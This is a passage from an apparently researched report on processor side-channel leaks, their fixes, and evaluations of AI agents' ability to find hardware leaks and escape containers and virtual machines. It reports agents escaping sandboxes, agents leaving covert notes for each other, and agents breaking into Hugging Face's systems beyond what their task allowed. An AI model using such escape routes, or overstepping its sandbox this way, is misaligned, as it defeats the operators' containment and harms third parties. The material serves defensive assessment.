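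Copying the key took about 24 minutes of the average run. One preparatory step took most of the time, anywhere from half an hour to three days. A key replaced every hour would usually have expired before the first attack finished. But on these figures, an attacker who had already located the victim could find and copy the next key in about 40 minutes.

On Amazon's cloud, the same attack detected the victims' virtual machines but obtained none of their data. Amazon's hypervisor keeps guests' memory out of its own address space, so the array access after the mispredicted check could not reach it. Google later deployed a related defence, Address Space Isolation, on its affected machines. Google and Amazon also installed a Linux patch that removes this weakness from the hypervisor. Hertogh and colleagues doubt that developers can find every similar weakness, since the pattern is just an array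 access with a bounds check. Google had searched the same hypervisor for such code in 2020 and missed this instance.

Keeping guests' memory out of the hypervisor's reach protects it even against weaknesses that nobody has found. But it leaves the hypervisor's own data exposed, which could help an attacker who also has a software bug to exploit. Hertogh and colleagues estimate that the affected processors may still run four of Amazon's ten general-purpose Intel machine types and four of Google's twenty Intel types.

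### Repairs to branch prediction that later failed

Retpolines turn indirect branches into function returns, but Retbleed, published in 2022, showed that attackers could also influence return predictions on both Intel and AMD processors. Trujillo and Yan describe in *TONTOU* how AMD's kernel fix failed against a later attack, Inception. AMD's next fix reset the relevant prediction immediately before every return. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan published an attack that bypasses that fix too.

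The attack targets the short gap between a Spectre defence clearing or isolating the predictor and the processor using it. The developers of many defences had assumed that an attacker could not interfere in this gap. But an ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the processor and makes it run other kernel code. If the interruption falls in the gap, it can spoil the predictor again. The gap in AMD's defence is only two instructions long.

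On an AMD Zen 2 processor with the latest defences, an unprivileged program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. It found the file that holds the administrator's password hash in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. The rate is close to the 8 bytes per second of Branch Target Reuse, but this attack doesn't depend on a JIT compiler. The attacker needs to be able to run machine code on Linux, and could in principle do so from inside a container, because containers share the host's kernel.

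AMD released a patch, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. The researchers also caused wrong predictions on Intel processors but did not build a complete attack there. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) announcement states that the company has not seen a complete attack on its processors and plans no further guidance. Intel's chips may be harder to fix. The attack depends on the predictor returning to a consistent state, so clearing the predictor again after each interruption could make the wrong predictions more reliable. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that appears to help.

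Clearing a processor's branch predictions sometimes leaves some of them behind. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, used one process to read another's data on Intel processors with a bug in their microcode, the updatable code inside the chip. Because of the bug, an instruction that should have cleared all predictions for indirect branches left some predictions for returns in place.

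VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, exploited a transition that Linux's defences had overlooked. Part of a hypervisor often runs as an ordinary program on the host, such as QEMU, which emulates devices for the guest. Linux protected programs' predictions from each other when it switched between them, but the processor can go from running a guest to running QEMU without such a switch. The guest could therefore influence QEMU's predictions, according to the Linux documentation quoted in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025).

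The attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and obtained a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. A 256-bit key takes one second to copy at that rate, so nearly all the time must have gone to preparation and search. Linux now clears the predictor before the host program runs. Xen, another hypervisor, was not affected, because its guests communicate with the host through queues and the host's emulation is much less likely to run on the same core. The kernel's documentation describes the risk for user-space hypervisors in general. Firecracker also has a user-space hypervisor component, so a host that runs microVMs needs the fix too.

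### A leak that a web page can use

The browser attacks described earlier mostly read data in the process that ran the malicious page, but a flaw on some AMD processors can expose more. *TREVEX* (2026), which tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin with an automated tool, reports a leak called Floating Point Divider State Sampling, which exposes data from the circuit that divides numbers with fractional parts. The paper says an unprivileged program, and even a malicious website, can use it to obtain data from other security domains, including the operating system. Site isolation doesn't prevent this, because the data comes from outside the page's process.

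AMD (2026) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.0 out of 10, because the exposed data is limited and privileged code seldom uses this kind of arithmetic. A neighbouring program that does numerical work may use it far more often, so the rating is less reassuring for other tenants. Xen's *x86* (2026) advisory warns that an attacker might infer data belonging to other guests. Only AMD's first Zen generation and its successor, Zen+, appear to be affected, and operating systems and hypervisors can apply a fix.

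| Leak | Boundary it crosses | Processors affected | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF, 2018 | Guest to host and other guests | Intel, up to Coffee Lake | Cache flushing and core scheduling, then new hardware |
| MDS, 2019 | Between programs on one core | Intel | Clearing the core's buffers, with limits on SMT |
| Retbleed, 2022 | Program to kernel | Intel and AMD | Extra protection for returns |
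| Incomplete clearing, 2024 | Process to process | Two Intel core designs | Corrected microcode |
| VMScape, 2025 | Guest to the host's hypervisor program | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, several Intel generations | Clearing predictions before that program runs |
| L1TF Reloaded, 2025 | Guest to guest | Intel, up to Coffee Lake | Hypervisor patch, and keeping guests' memory out of its reach |
| Divider leak, 2026 | Program or web page to operating system, possibly guest to guest | AMD Zen and Zen+ | Processor setting |
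| TONTOU, 2026 | Program to kernel | AMD Zen 2, with wrong predictions also on Intel | AMD kernel patch |

### Channels that remain on a patched machine

Even with every fix installed, programs on different cores still compete for space in the largest cache. One program can fill part of the cache, wait, and then time its own reads. A slow read means another program has displaced its data. This method doesn't depend on a wrong prediction by the processor or a faulty check.

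Ge and colleagues cite attacks from 2015 that used this method to extract encryption keys from a program on another core. Such a channel reveals only which memory locations the victim used, so programmers can protect a key by writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key.

That remedy doesn't work against a covert channel, because the sender leaks on purpose. Two cooperating virtual machines can signal through the same shared cache. According to Ge and colleagues, a covert channel can generally carry data orders of magnitude faster than a side channel that uses the same mechanism. Researchers have also built covert channels through the connections between cores and memory. In 2019 no mainstream processor could divide the capacity of those connections strictly enough to prevent this. Intel had a feature for limiting each core's share, but the limits were approximate.

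Ge and colleagues considered covert channels in public clouds impossible to prevent and not worth trying to prevent, because a virtual machine with internet access can simply send its data out. This reasoning does not apply to a virtual machine that an operator has cut off from the network. If a cooperating program on the same host has network access, the shared hardware may be the confined machine's only way to get data out. An operator who relies on cutting off the network therefore also has to consider what else runs on the host.

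### What the usual defences cost and leave open

Hertogh and colleagues list what an attacker's virtual machine can still read through L1TF under different defences. The table leaves out the attacker's own data, which is nearly always readable.

| Flushing the L1 cache | SMT on | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling | SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests |
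| On some entries to a guest | Host and other guests | Host | Some host data | Some host data |
| On every entry to a guest | Host and other guests | Host | Nothing more | Nothing more |

Google and Amazon used core scheduling and flushed the cache on some entries into a guest. This protects guests from attacking each other directly but leaves the host's memory readable, which L1TF Reloaded exploited. Strict core scheduling prevents this by pausing one hardware thread whenever the hypervisor runs on the other, but it greatly reduces performance.

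Flushing a cache helps only when programs take turns using it. If two programs run on different cores that share a cache, one can observe the cache while the other is using it. Flushing also slows the next program, which has to fetch its data again. The slowdown is tolerable for a small cache, but Ge and colleagues found that flushing the largest one would slow programs a great deal.

Core scheduling leaves the second hardware thread idle when no trusted program is available to run on it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling* page warns that on a lightly loaded machine, performance may be worse than with SMT turned off. Core scheduling also doesn't protect the kernel from a program on the neighbouring thread, so some MDS attacks remain possible. The operator must specify which programs trust each other, because Linux initially treats them all as trusted.

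Turning SMT off is the only complete defence against many attacks between hardware threads, according to the kernel documentation in AlmaLinux's *Attack vector controls*. It reduces the number of programs that can run at once and slows the machine, and Linux's default settings for these attacks leave SMT on. With SMT off, programs still take turns on each core and share the largest cache, and AMD's divider leak still works.

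A dedicated host is a physical machine that a cloud provider reserves for one customer. Hertogh and colleagues ran their experiments on such hosts to avoid putting other customers' data at risk. Google and Amazon confirmed that their dedicated hosts run the same hardware and software as their shared ones, so one virtual machine on a dedicated host can still attack another, or the host itself. For an operator running many AI agents, a dedicated host protects other customers from the agents but doesn't isolate the agents from each other. The operator also has to pay for the whole machine, even when much of it is idle.

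A research design called Quarantine keeps the hypervisor and the guests permanently on different cores. Hertogh and colleagues say this would stop L1TF and every other speculative leak within a core. They also note that Quarantine's published tests do not include performance results for more than one virtual machine, and the cores still share caches.

### Time protection

Researchers working on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have tried to remove timing channels more systematically. Machine-checked proofs already showed that seL4 keeps programs' memory separate, but the proofs left out timing. Ge and colleagues proposed adding "time protection", a set of mechanisms that stop one group of programs from affecting how fast another group runs. The kernel applies it to every program, so it doesn't depend on their cooperation.

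The kernel clears the parts of a core that programs use in turn and divides the caches that they use at the same time. It can divide a cache because each page of memory can occupy only certain sets of cache lines. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same "colour", so the kernel can give different groups of programs different colours to stop them displacing each other's data. A cache of size S with w lines per set has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size. With 4-kilobyte pages, a one-megabyte cache with 16 lines per set has 16 colours. A 32-kilobyte cache with eight lines per set has only one, so the kernel has to clear it instead.

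The time a flush takes can reveal how much data the previous program changed, because the cache must write changed data back to memory. The kernel therefore waits until the longest possible flush would have finished before it starts the next program. It also gives each group its own copy of the kernel's code and most of the kernel's data, because shared kernel memory leaves traces in the caches too.

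Ge and colleagues measured low overhead on x86 and Arm processors, but the design has other drawbacks. Groups can no longer share memory pages, even read-only ones, so total memory use may rise. Channels between SMT threads remain, because dividing everything the threads share would amount to building separate cores. The kernel also cannot divide the connections to memory, so to confine a program that is trying to signal, the machine must run only one group at a time across all its cores. Few commercial clouds could accept that restriction, but an operator might accept it for a few highly sensitive tasks.

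The original evidence for time protection came from measurements, and extending seL4's proofs to cover it has been difficult. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that the mechanism now also works on RISC-V processors with added hardware support. The first plan for the proof was to record every memory address that the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs, because they relied on certain operations changing nothing and those operations now changed the record. More than 685 breakages remained after the team repaired the first ones.

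## Whether AI systems can find new hardware leaks

People found most of the known processor leaks, and operators usually learned of a leak at about the time a patch became available. If an AI system found one while working inside a sandbox, the operator might get neither a warning nor a patch. What AI systems have found so far helps show how realistic this danger is.

A report that an AI system discovered a hardware leak can mean three different things. The system may have reproduced a published attack by getting a known technique to work on a particular machine. It may have found a new instance of a known kind of leak, which was unreported but works in a familiar way. L1TF Reloaded, a human discovery, is an example of this second kind, since it combined a newly found bounds check in the hypervisor with an old processor flaw. Or the system may have found a new kind of leak, with an unfamiliar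 mechanism, as Spectre's was to engineers who assumed that wrong predictions were harmless.

An operator who installs every patch has a good defence against reproductions of known attacks. A new instance of a known kind of leak can get past the patches, but it may still fail if the secret is out of reach. When Hertogh and colleagues tried L1TF Reloaded on Amazon's cloud, for example, they could not reach other guests' memory. A new kind of leak could cross a boundary that nobody has thought to defend.

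### Automated search without language models

Programs that search for hardware leaks are older than AI agents. Osiris (2021) generates short sequences of instructions, runs them and looks for timing differences that could reveal a secret (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025, *μRL*). Revizor (2022) looks for cases in which a processor reveals more than a formal contract allows (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *ProcReverser*). Transynther (2020) found an unreported attack by varying known Meltdown attacks, and Tol and colleagues point out that mild random changes were enough.

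Random changes are less useful for finding leaks that differ more from known attacks. On one Intel processor, Tol and colleagues counted 12,598 usable instructions, which gives about 10⁴¹ possible sequences of ten. A program can try only a tiny fraction of these, so the earlier tools limited either the types of instruction or the length of the sequence.

The tool in *TREVEX* looks for any unexpected flow of data between programs during speculation, and it needs neither the processor's design files nor a contract. Besides the AMD divider leak, it found a new variant of a known flaw in AMD chips, in which the processor briefly calculates with a wrong number. It also showed that chips from Zhaoxin, a Chinese manufacturer, have this flaw, and filled gaps in manufacturers' documentation.

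These leaks are all new instances of known kinds. The divider leak comes closest to a new kind, but MDS had already shown that leftover data from shared parts of a core can reach another program. The developers also used lessons from earlier speculative-execution attacks to design the search. Still, their results are a baseline for judging AI systems, because a tool without a language model found a leak that a malicious website could use.

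### Reinforcement learning on Intel processors

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. AutoCAT (2023) used this method to find timing attacks on caches without being given their structure. Tol and colleagues applied the same method to speculative execution on two Intel processors, a Skylake-X and a newer Raptor Lake.

Their program was a small neural network that learned by choosing instructions and running them. A commercial OpenAI model converted the instructions into numbers for the network but did not choose them. The network received a reward when the processor discarded speculative work, and a larger one when a test value leaked. The researchers collected 47 days of results across the two machines. The OpenAI service cost $2.46 in total, excluding the computers and the researchers' time.

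The researchers then examined the highest-scoring sequences by hand and sorted them into eight mechanisms that they had not seen documented before. Three worked on the Skylake-X processor and seven on the Raptor Lake processor, including two that worked on both. One mechanism involved an instruction that Intel documents as making the processor finish earlier work before it continues, but in some combinations the processor kept speculating.

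Each mechanism is a new way to make the processor run ahead by mistake, which is only one part of an attack. In the main tests, the sequences leaked values that the test program had supplied. The researchers also used one mechanism in the original Meltdown attack to read a chosen value from kernel memory, but they first switched off the kernel patch that blocks Meltdown. They did not show that any of the eight mechanisms could cross a boundary on a fully patched machine. A standard speculation barrier stopped every leak they counted, because they used that as the test for a leak.

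By the definitions above, the mechanisms that Tol and colleagues describe as new classes are new instances, because researchers already knew that many events inside a processor can cause it to discard work. The study does not compare the network with random search over the same number of days, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed.

The search also depended on being able to use machine instructions freely. A JavaScript or WebAssembly program cannot do this, because the compiler selects the instructions. Some of the instructions in the study are obsolete or highly specialised, and a JIT compiler would probably rarely produce them. The results therefore matter more for containers and virtual machines that run arbitrary compiled programs than for language-level sandboxes.

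### Language models and published attacks

Unlike these search programs, language models have been trained on much of the published research. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use it to produce two working attacks, Spectre variant 1 and a timing attack on a shared cache.

The models first worked from their own knowledge. They received a description of the task and the vulnerable code, and they could compile and run their attempts. The researchers then gave them short documents about the steps the models had got wrong. AI agents wrote these documents by comparing the failed attempts with a working attack the researchers had supplied and annotated. The table gives the results on an AMD processor, with ten runs for each figure. The costs and times are averages for the Spectre attack with documents.

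| Model | Spectre, own knowledge | Spectre, with documents | Cache attack, with documents | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $3.01 | 5.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $2.30 | 4.7 minutes |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $1.25 | 5.8 minutes |

None of the models produced a working cache attack from its own knowledge. With documents, the success rates were similar on an Intel and an Arm processor. Ten runs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the improvement from the documents is large. A human expert had to revise five of GPT-4o's eight documents for the Spectre attack and one of Qwen3-Coder's six, but none of Claude's five.

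The tasks were easier than a real theft. Dipta and colleagues supplied code that they knew to be vulnerable, and they counted a Spectre run as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret's bytes. The cache attack only had to produce a measurable difference in timing. They also tested the models on five other versions of the vulnerable code, and the models succeeded in 40% to 80% of those runs. The researchers state that they found no new vulnerabilities.

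A separate test with Qwen3-Coder on the Arm processor suggests that the model needs both the documents and tools for measuring the hardware to succeed often. A single agent never succeeded with only the tools, but succeeded in half its runs when it also had the documents. A pair of agents succeeded in one run out of ten with only the documents and in seven out of ten with both. Code in a language-level sandbox usually has no access to measuring tools, so these success rates probably overstate what the same models could do from inside one.

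### New side channels on the iPhone

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models found new side channels, though in an operating system rather than a processor. The team studied what an ordinary iPhone app with no special permissions can learn about the user's activity in other apps. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro documentation, the limits on what such an app may do, and a list of 11 channels from earlier research. The model then proposed new things to measure, and a verification step, also based on Gemini, checked whether each one was possible and informative.

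Of Gemini's 80 proposals, 39 passed. Of the rest, 30 gave the app too little information, ten broke iOS's rules for apps, and one was a repeat. Grok 3 found 19 channels in 50 proposals. GPT-4o is listed as finding 34 in 60, but the published breakdown of its proposals adds up to 70, so its result is less certain.

The accepted channels included changes in the phone's free disk space and the time the graphics processor took to finish a small task. A classifier using the system's selected channels identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy, and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7% accuracy. Blocking the channels known from earlier studies would have given users little protection, because accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites after the team removed all of those channels.

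At the reported rates, generating and checking 80 proposals cost about $1.76 and took about an hour. People installed the apps, prepared accounts and matched activities an agent had found in the Android apps to those in the iPhone versions, but they did not review each proposed channel by hand.

Xu and colleagues call a channel new if nobody had reported that an ordinary iPhone app could exploit it. They acknowledge that the underlying effects, such as competition for a shared cache, were already known. The new channels reveal what a user is doing, not the contents of memory. But a language-level sandbox also gives programs documented functions, and a model could search those for unexpected timing information in much the same way. An operator could run that search before giving an AI system access to the functions.

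### Mapping an unfamiliar processor

To adapt a Spectre-class attack to an unfamiliar processor, an attacker needs to know how the processor makes predictions. Lyu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could work this out through experiments. The agents used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and studied two commercial processors and a simulated one. All three processors used RISC-V, an open instruction set.

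Human researchers had already attacked both commercial chips. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), a team from the CISPA research centre in Germany and KU Leuven in Belgium showed that all the major Spectre variants worked on them. On one chip, the XuanTie C910, the team read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second.

Lyu and colleagues wrote 26 questions about processor properties that affect such attacks, such as how many return addresses the processor can store and whether one process's branch history affects predictions in another. For each question, they gave the agents the required answer format and a way to run programs on the processor. The agents designed the experiments, wrote the programs and interpreted the measurements without an expert's help.

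The researchers had independent answers to 16 of the questions for the C910 and 20 for the simulated processor. The agents answered correctly in 81.3% of attempts on the C910 and 83.0% on the simulated processor. Given five attempts at each question, the agents got all but one right at least once. On the other commercial chip, the SiFive P550, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, but the researchers did not check these against independent answers. Attempts on the C910 and the simulated processor used an average of nearly 13 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

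Much of this success came from dividing the work and checking the evidence. A single agent without the extra checks was right in only about 18% of attempts. Even a team of five agents sometimes drew conclusions without making a necessary comparison. In one case, the team concluded from a persistent timing difference that the processor was fetching data in advance, although the researchers had turned that feature off. A program that compared the measurements with the original plan detected the missing comparison and had the agents run it.

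Lyu and colleagues report no new leak. To prepare for attacks and defences, their agents did the work that specialists used to repeat by hand for each processor.

### How quickly this could change

The table sorts the results by the three achievements.

| Achievement | Search without language models | Reinforcement learning | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a published attack | The tool in *TREVEX* detected known flaws on affected processors | Tol and colleagues rediscovered known leaks | Up to nine runs in ten for Spectre on AMD, with supplied documents |
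| Finding a new instance | The AMD divider leak and others | Eight ways to trigger mistaken speculation | 39 iPhone channels, but no new processor leak |
| Finding a new kind | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The strongest reason to expect rapid progress is that a computer can test many attempts automatically. A researcher can put a known value in memory, run a program and check whether the value leaks. Tol and colleagues argue that with such a test, running more agents could be enough to surpass human researchers. Runs like Claude's in the Spectre experiment also cost only $3 each, so $100,000 would pay for more than 33,000 of them.

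AI systems have already made discoveries at about that price in cryptography, a related field. Forkast reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in 60 hours. It also found an attack on the AES cipher in a week, and one of these attacks cost roughly $100,000. In cryptography, an "attack" can be a method too slow to use in practice, but finding one still requires original work. The models in the hardware studies were weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder from mid-2025.

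However, a cipher has a complete public specification and most commercial processors do not, so a model has to infer how a chip works from its behavior. Tol and colleagues add that manufacturers may not fully understand their own chips either, because they buy parts of the design from other companies and engineers leave. The RISC-V study suggests that agents can recover some of the missing information by experiment. Secrecy therefore probably slows agents down without stopping them, at least for properties that someone has thought to ask about.

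Noise is another obstacle, because a failed attempt may mean that the processor is safe or that the measurement was poor. In the test on the Arm processor, the agent working alone often attributed its failures to the processor's defences or to noise when the cause was a mistake in its own code. Better tools and independent checks reduced such errors in both studies. In the RISC-V study, five agents sharing the work used about four times as many tokens as a single agent, but the evidence checks did not add to that total.

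Models also have few complete examples of hardware attacks to learn from. Dipta and colleagues suggest this is one reason their models did poorly without documents, and the models' improvement when given documents supports that explanation. The shortage is likely to ease as each published study gives later models more to learn from.

Automatic tests work well for reproductions and for many new instances of known kinds of leak, because researchers know what a success would look like. But someone looking for a new kind of leak may not know which boundary to test or which effect to measure. The search in *TREVEX* comes closest to solving this problem because it accepts any unexpected flow of data, but it covers only speculative leaks.

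People also need time to interpret what a search finds. Forkast reports that researchers took nearly a month to confirm the AES result, about four times as long as Mythos took to find it. A hardware leak can be easier to confirm, but defenders still have to work out its cause, which processors it affects and how to stop it. An attacker can skip most of that work, because the leak only has to work on one machine. Faster discovery could therefore help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Anthropic similarly warns about software flaws, although it expects defenders to benefit more in the long run.

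### Could a model have found Spectre?

Some people interested in AI risk have proposed a direct test of whether AI could find a new kind of leak, which is to ask whether a model could have discovered Spectre unaided if nobody else had. This would test the hardest part of the work, since having the idea is much harder than writing an attack from a one-paragraph description. One view is that finding Spectre took reasoning from first principles, and that nobody would have found it by looking for patterns in data collected from a processor.

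The difficulty is contamination, meaning that the answer is already in the model's training data. Every current language model was trained on text about Spectre. Removing the papers that name it would not be enough, because the idea also appears in later processor manuals, compiler documentation and comments in the Linux kernel's code.

Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 2018. But that model would have less text to learn from, and much of current models' skill at running experiments comes from more recent methods and examples. If the model failed, researchers couldn't tell whether the task was too hard or the model was too weak.

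A model that found Spectre from the literature that preceded it would show that it could combine published ideas, as the human discoverers did. It might still be unable to find a leak for which the groundwork did not yet exist. Researchers had published cache attacks by 2006 and attacks on branch prediction by 2007. Several groups discovered Spectre independently at about the same time, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available.

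Search tools without a language model have a similar problem, because their designers know about Spectre and can use that knowledge to guide the search. Tol and colleagues rewarded their network for discarded speculative work because research since 2018 had shown that such work can leak data. An engineer in 2015 would have had little reason to choose that reward.

Testing with less famous flaws would reduce contamination, although a model may have read about those too. Researchers could also build artificial processors with hidden flaws. The RISC-V study used a related method, changing the simulated processor's settings and hiding them from the agents. When the researchers increased the number of return addresses the processor could store from 8 to 16, the agents measured both values correctly. The agents scored about as well on the simulator as on the C910, whose design is public, so memorised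 answers probably do not explain most of their success. But the simulator's code is public too, and the questions for the two processors were not identical. Designers can also only include flaws they can imagine, so artificial flaws are a better test of whether agents can find new instances of known kinds of flaw than of whether they can find new kinds.

The cleanest test is whether a model can find flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic has tested its Claude Mythos Preview model this way on software. For hardware, researchers could give a model a recent, fully patched processor and ask the manufacturer whether it already knew about any flaws the model found. If it did not, researchers would still have to compare each flaw's mechanism with earlier work before calling it a new kind of leak.

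## What AI agents have done when set against real sandboxes

In the hardware studies, researchers asked AI systems to find or reproduce a leak. Other teams have told agents to escape from working sandboxes. Some of these tests cover language-level sandboxes, while others cover containers and virtual machines.

### JavaScript engines

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn a known software bug into a working attack. It contains 898 real bugs, including 185 in V8. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. The agent has two hours to get code running with rights it should not have, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden value called a flag. A second AI agent checks that the attack used the intended bug. In the main runs, the V8 Sandbox and memory address randomisation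 were off.

*ExploitBench*, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests agents on 41 V8 bugs with the V8 Sandbox on. The agent sees the fix for each bug, and the top score requires control of the whole V8 process. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its own models and that the benchmark's developers verified the tests.

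A third test, by Anthropic, uses SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. According to hugobowne's summary, the model is given 50 types of crash that an earlier model found, and it must read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Alderson gives the success rates in *has mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe*.

| Test | Help for the agent | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
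| ExploitGym, V8 tasks | Source code, triggering input, two defences off | 38 of 185 bugs | 2 of 185 bugs |
| ExploitBench | The fix for each bug | 21 of 41 bugs | None |
| Firefox test | Known crashes | 72.4% of attempts | Under 1% of attempts |

The three success rates are not comparable, because the bugs and the help given to the models differ. But all three rose sharply between two Anthropic models. OpenAI's models also improved, from 15 V8 tasks solved in ExploitGym by GPT-5.4 to 27 by its successor, GPT-5.5. Turning on the standard defences substantially reduced success across the benchmark but did not eliminate it.

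A low score in ExploitGym is also hard to interpret, because some of its tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that by July none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. The models must have produced a correct answer at least once for each of the other 700, but OpenAI's grader did not check whether the agent had used the intended bug.

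These tests ran the engine outside the browser, so the agents did not also have to escape the browser's process sandbox. Anthropic reports separately that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's.

None of the three tests includes a side-channel task, and no published evaluation of a language-level sandbox appears to include one. Their scoring would also miss most side-channel attacks, because ExploitGym and the top tier of ExploitBench require the agent to run code it should not be able to run, and the Firefox test requires it to copy a file's contents. An agent that read a neighbour's password through a Spectre-class attack and did nothing else would fail all three.

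### Containers

A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, groups six benchmarks of escapes and other hostile behaviour. The benchmarks do not all measure the same ability. For example, RedCode tests whether agents will run or write code already known to be risky, while SandboxEval tests for data leaks and unwanted network access in a framework for testing AI models.

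SandboxEscapeBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the benchmark closest to a real escape. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line inside a container and asked them to read a file on the host. The host was a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still confined. Each of the 18 tasks contains a deliberate weakness, such as an insecure setting or an old kernel flaw.

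In the first round, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, no model solved a task at either of the two hardest levels. A few months later, Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many, so the comparison overstates how much the model had improved. All 14 of its failed attempts ended with the agent crashing the sandbox.

Marchand and colleagues left out hardware side channels, arguing that these need specialised equipment and timing conditions that don't suit a standard test. Not all Spectre-class attacks need specialised equipment, since Google's 2021 demonstration ran in visitors' own browsers. The point about timing is stronger, because the time needed to prepare an attack like L1TF Reloaded varies so much that a fair time limit would be hard to set. Since hardware side channels were left out for practical reasons,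 the results don't show whether agents can exploit them.

### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits tested a stronger boundary, an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how the engineer gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber full control inside the virtual machine and told it to break out and read a file on the host. The agent worked for hours with little guidance, and the engineer mainly had to restart the computer when the agent froze it.

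Trail of Bits counts three escapes, all through software bugs. The first is debatable. After about an hour, the host froze while the agent was testing an attack it had written for a recently disclosed flaw. The engineer counted this as an escape because the attack would probably have succeeded with a little more work.

The engineer then installed every update the Linux distribution offered, but the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the distribution. For the third round, the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code with as few features as possible. Over about 12 hours, the agent found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again. This attack also relied on a kernel flaw that Linux's developers had fixed, but the fix had not reached the distribution. Faster updates would have broken the second and third attacks as the agent carried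 them out, but they would not have removed the unknown flaws.

During the third round the agent noticed that Linux's defences against processor leaks were switched off on the host. It tried to read the host's memory through a hardware leak, but the method was too unreliable to use, so it returned to looking for bugs.

The agent did not escape from Firecracker, Amazon's microVM system, but it did hang the host through kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed in newer versions. On a cloud machine, such a hang would interrupt every customer's work. Trail of Bits does not say how long the run lasted and thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. This was one run by one model, but the same model had repeatedly defeated the ordinary virtual machine, so the result supports the view that sharing less software makes escape harder.

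### OpenAI's own sandboxes

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, reports that agents told to exchange test secrets between separate virtual machines did so through the hardware they shared. DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026) reports that agents in other experiments in the same programme escaped lightweight virtual machines by exploiting software bugs and ran code on the host. A lightweight virtual machine is therefore not guaranteed to contain a capable agent, even though Firecracker held in the Trail of Bits test. OpenAI's programme was far larger than that test, using hundreds of billions of tokens, and led to fixes in several isolation products, including gVisor.

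In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with some safeguards off, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software-package service that their sandboxes were allowed to use. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Why bugs have worked better so far

In nearly all of these cases, people had asked the agents to attack the sandbox and often helped them. When Marchand and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness a task contained, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled. Some of OpenAI's agents had source code and technical documents, and the Trail of Bits agent had a host without processor defences. The results therefore show what agents can do under favourable conditions, not how often an agent doing ordinary work would try to escape. The Hugging Face incident is different because the agents had a hacking task,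 but nobody had told them to leave their sandbox or attack another company.

Software bugs suited these tasks better than side-channel reads. Most of the tests rewarded an agent for acting outside the sandbox, which a read alone does not allow. Bugs also give an agent clearer feedback. If a program crashes in the same place each time, the agent can work out what it changed, whereas a failed timing measurement may just be noise.

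Bugs were also plentiful. The agents in ExploitGym and SandboxEscapeBench knew or could assume that a weakness was present, and the Trail of Bits agent found new bugs within hours. An agent that can exploit a bug has little reason to spend time on a slow and unreliable side channel.

Agents also tend to take the easiest route. In SandboxEscapeBench, they found four escape routes the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login details. Before and during the Hugging Face incident, agents left notes for one another in the package service. This is a storage channel in Lampson's terms, and using it requires no knowledge of the processor.

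### Why side-channel reads may still be within reach

Published reports describe very few attempts by agents to read secrets through a side channel, so the lack of successes is weak evidence that agents can't do it. Trail of Bits reports one attempt, which the agent gave up to pursue bugs instead, and it was against a virtual machine rather than a language-level sandbox. A language-level sandbox may make the secret easier to reach, but it gives an agent less control over machine instructions and fewer measuring tools.

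The failed attempt is also better evidence of the agent's limits than of the hardware's security. The computer had an AMD Zen 3 processor, a type that VMScape affects, so human researchers had already shown that leaks of this general kind can work on that family of processors when the defences are missing. A better-prepared agent, or the same agent with more time, might have succeeded.

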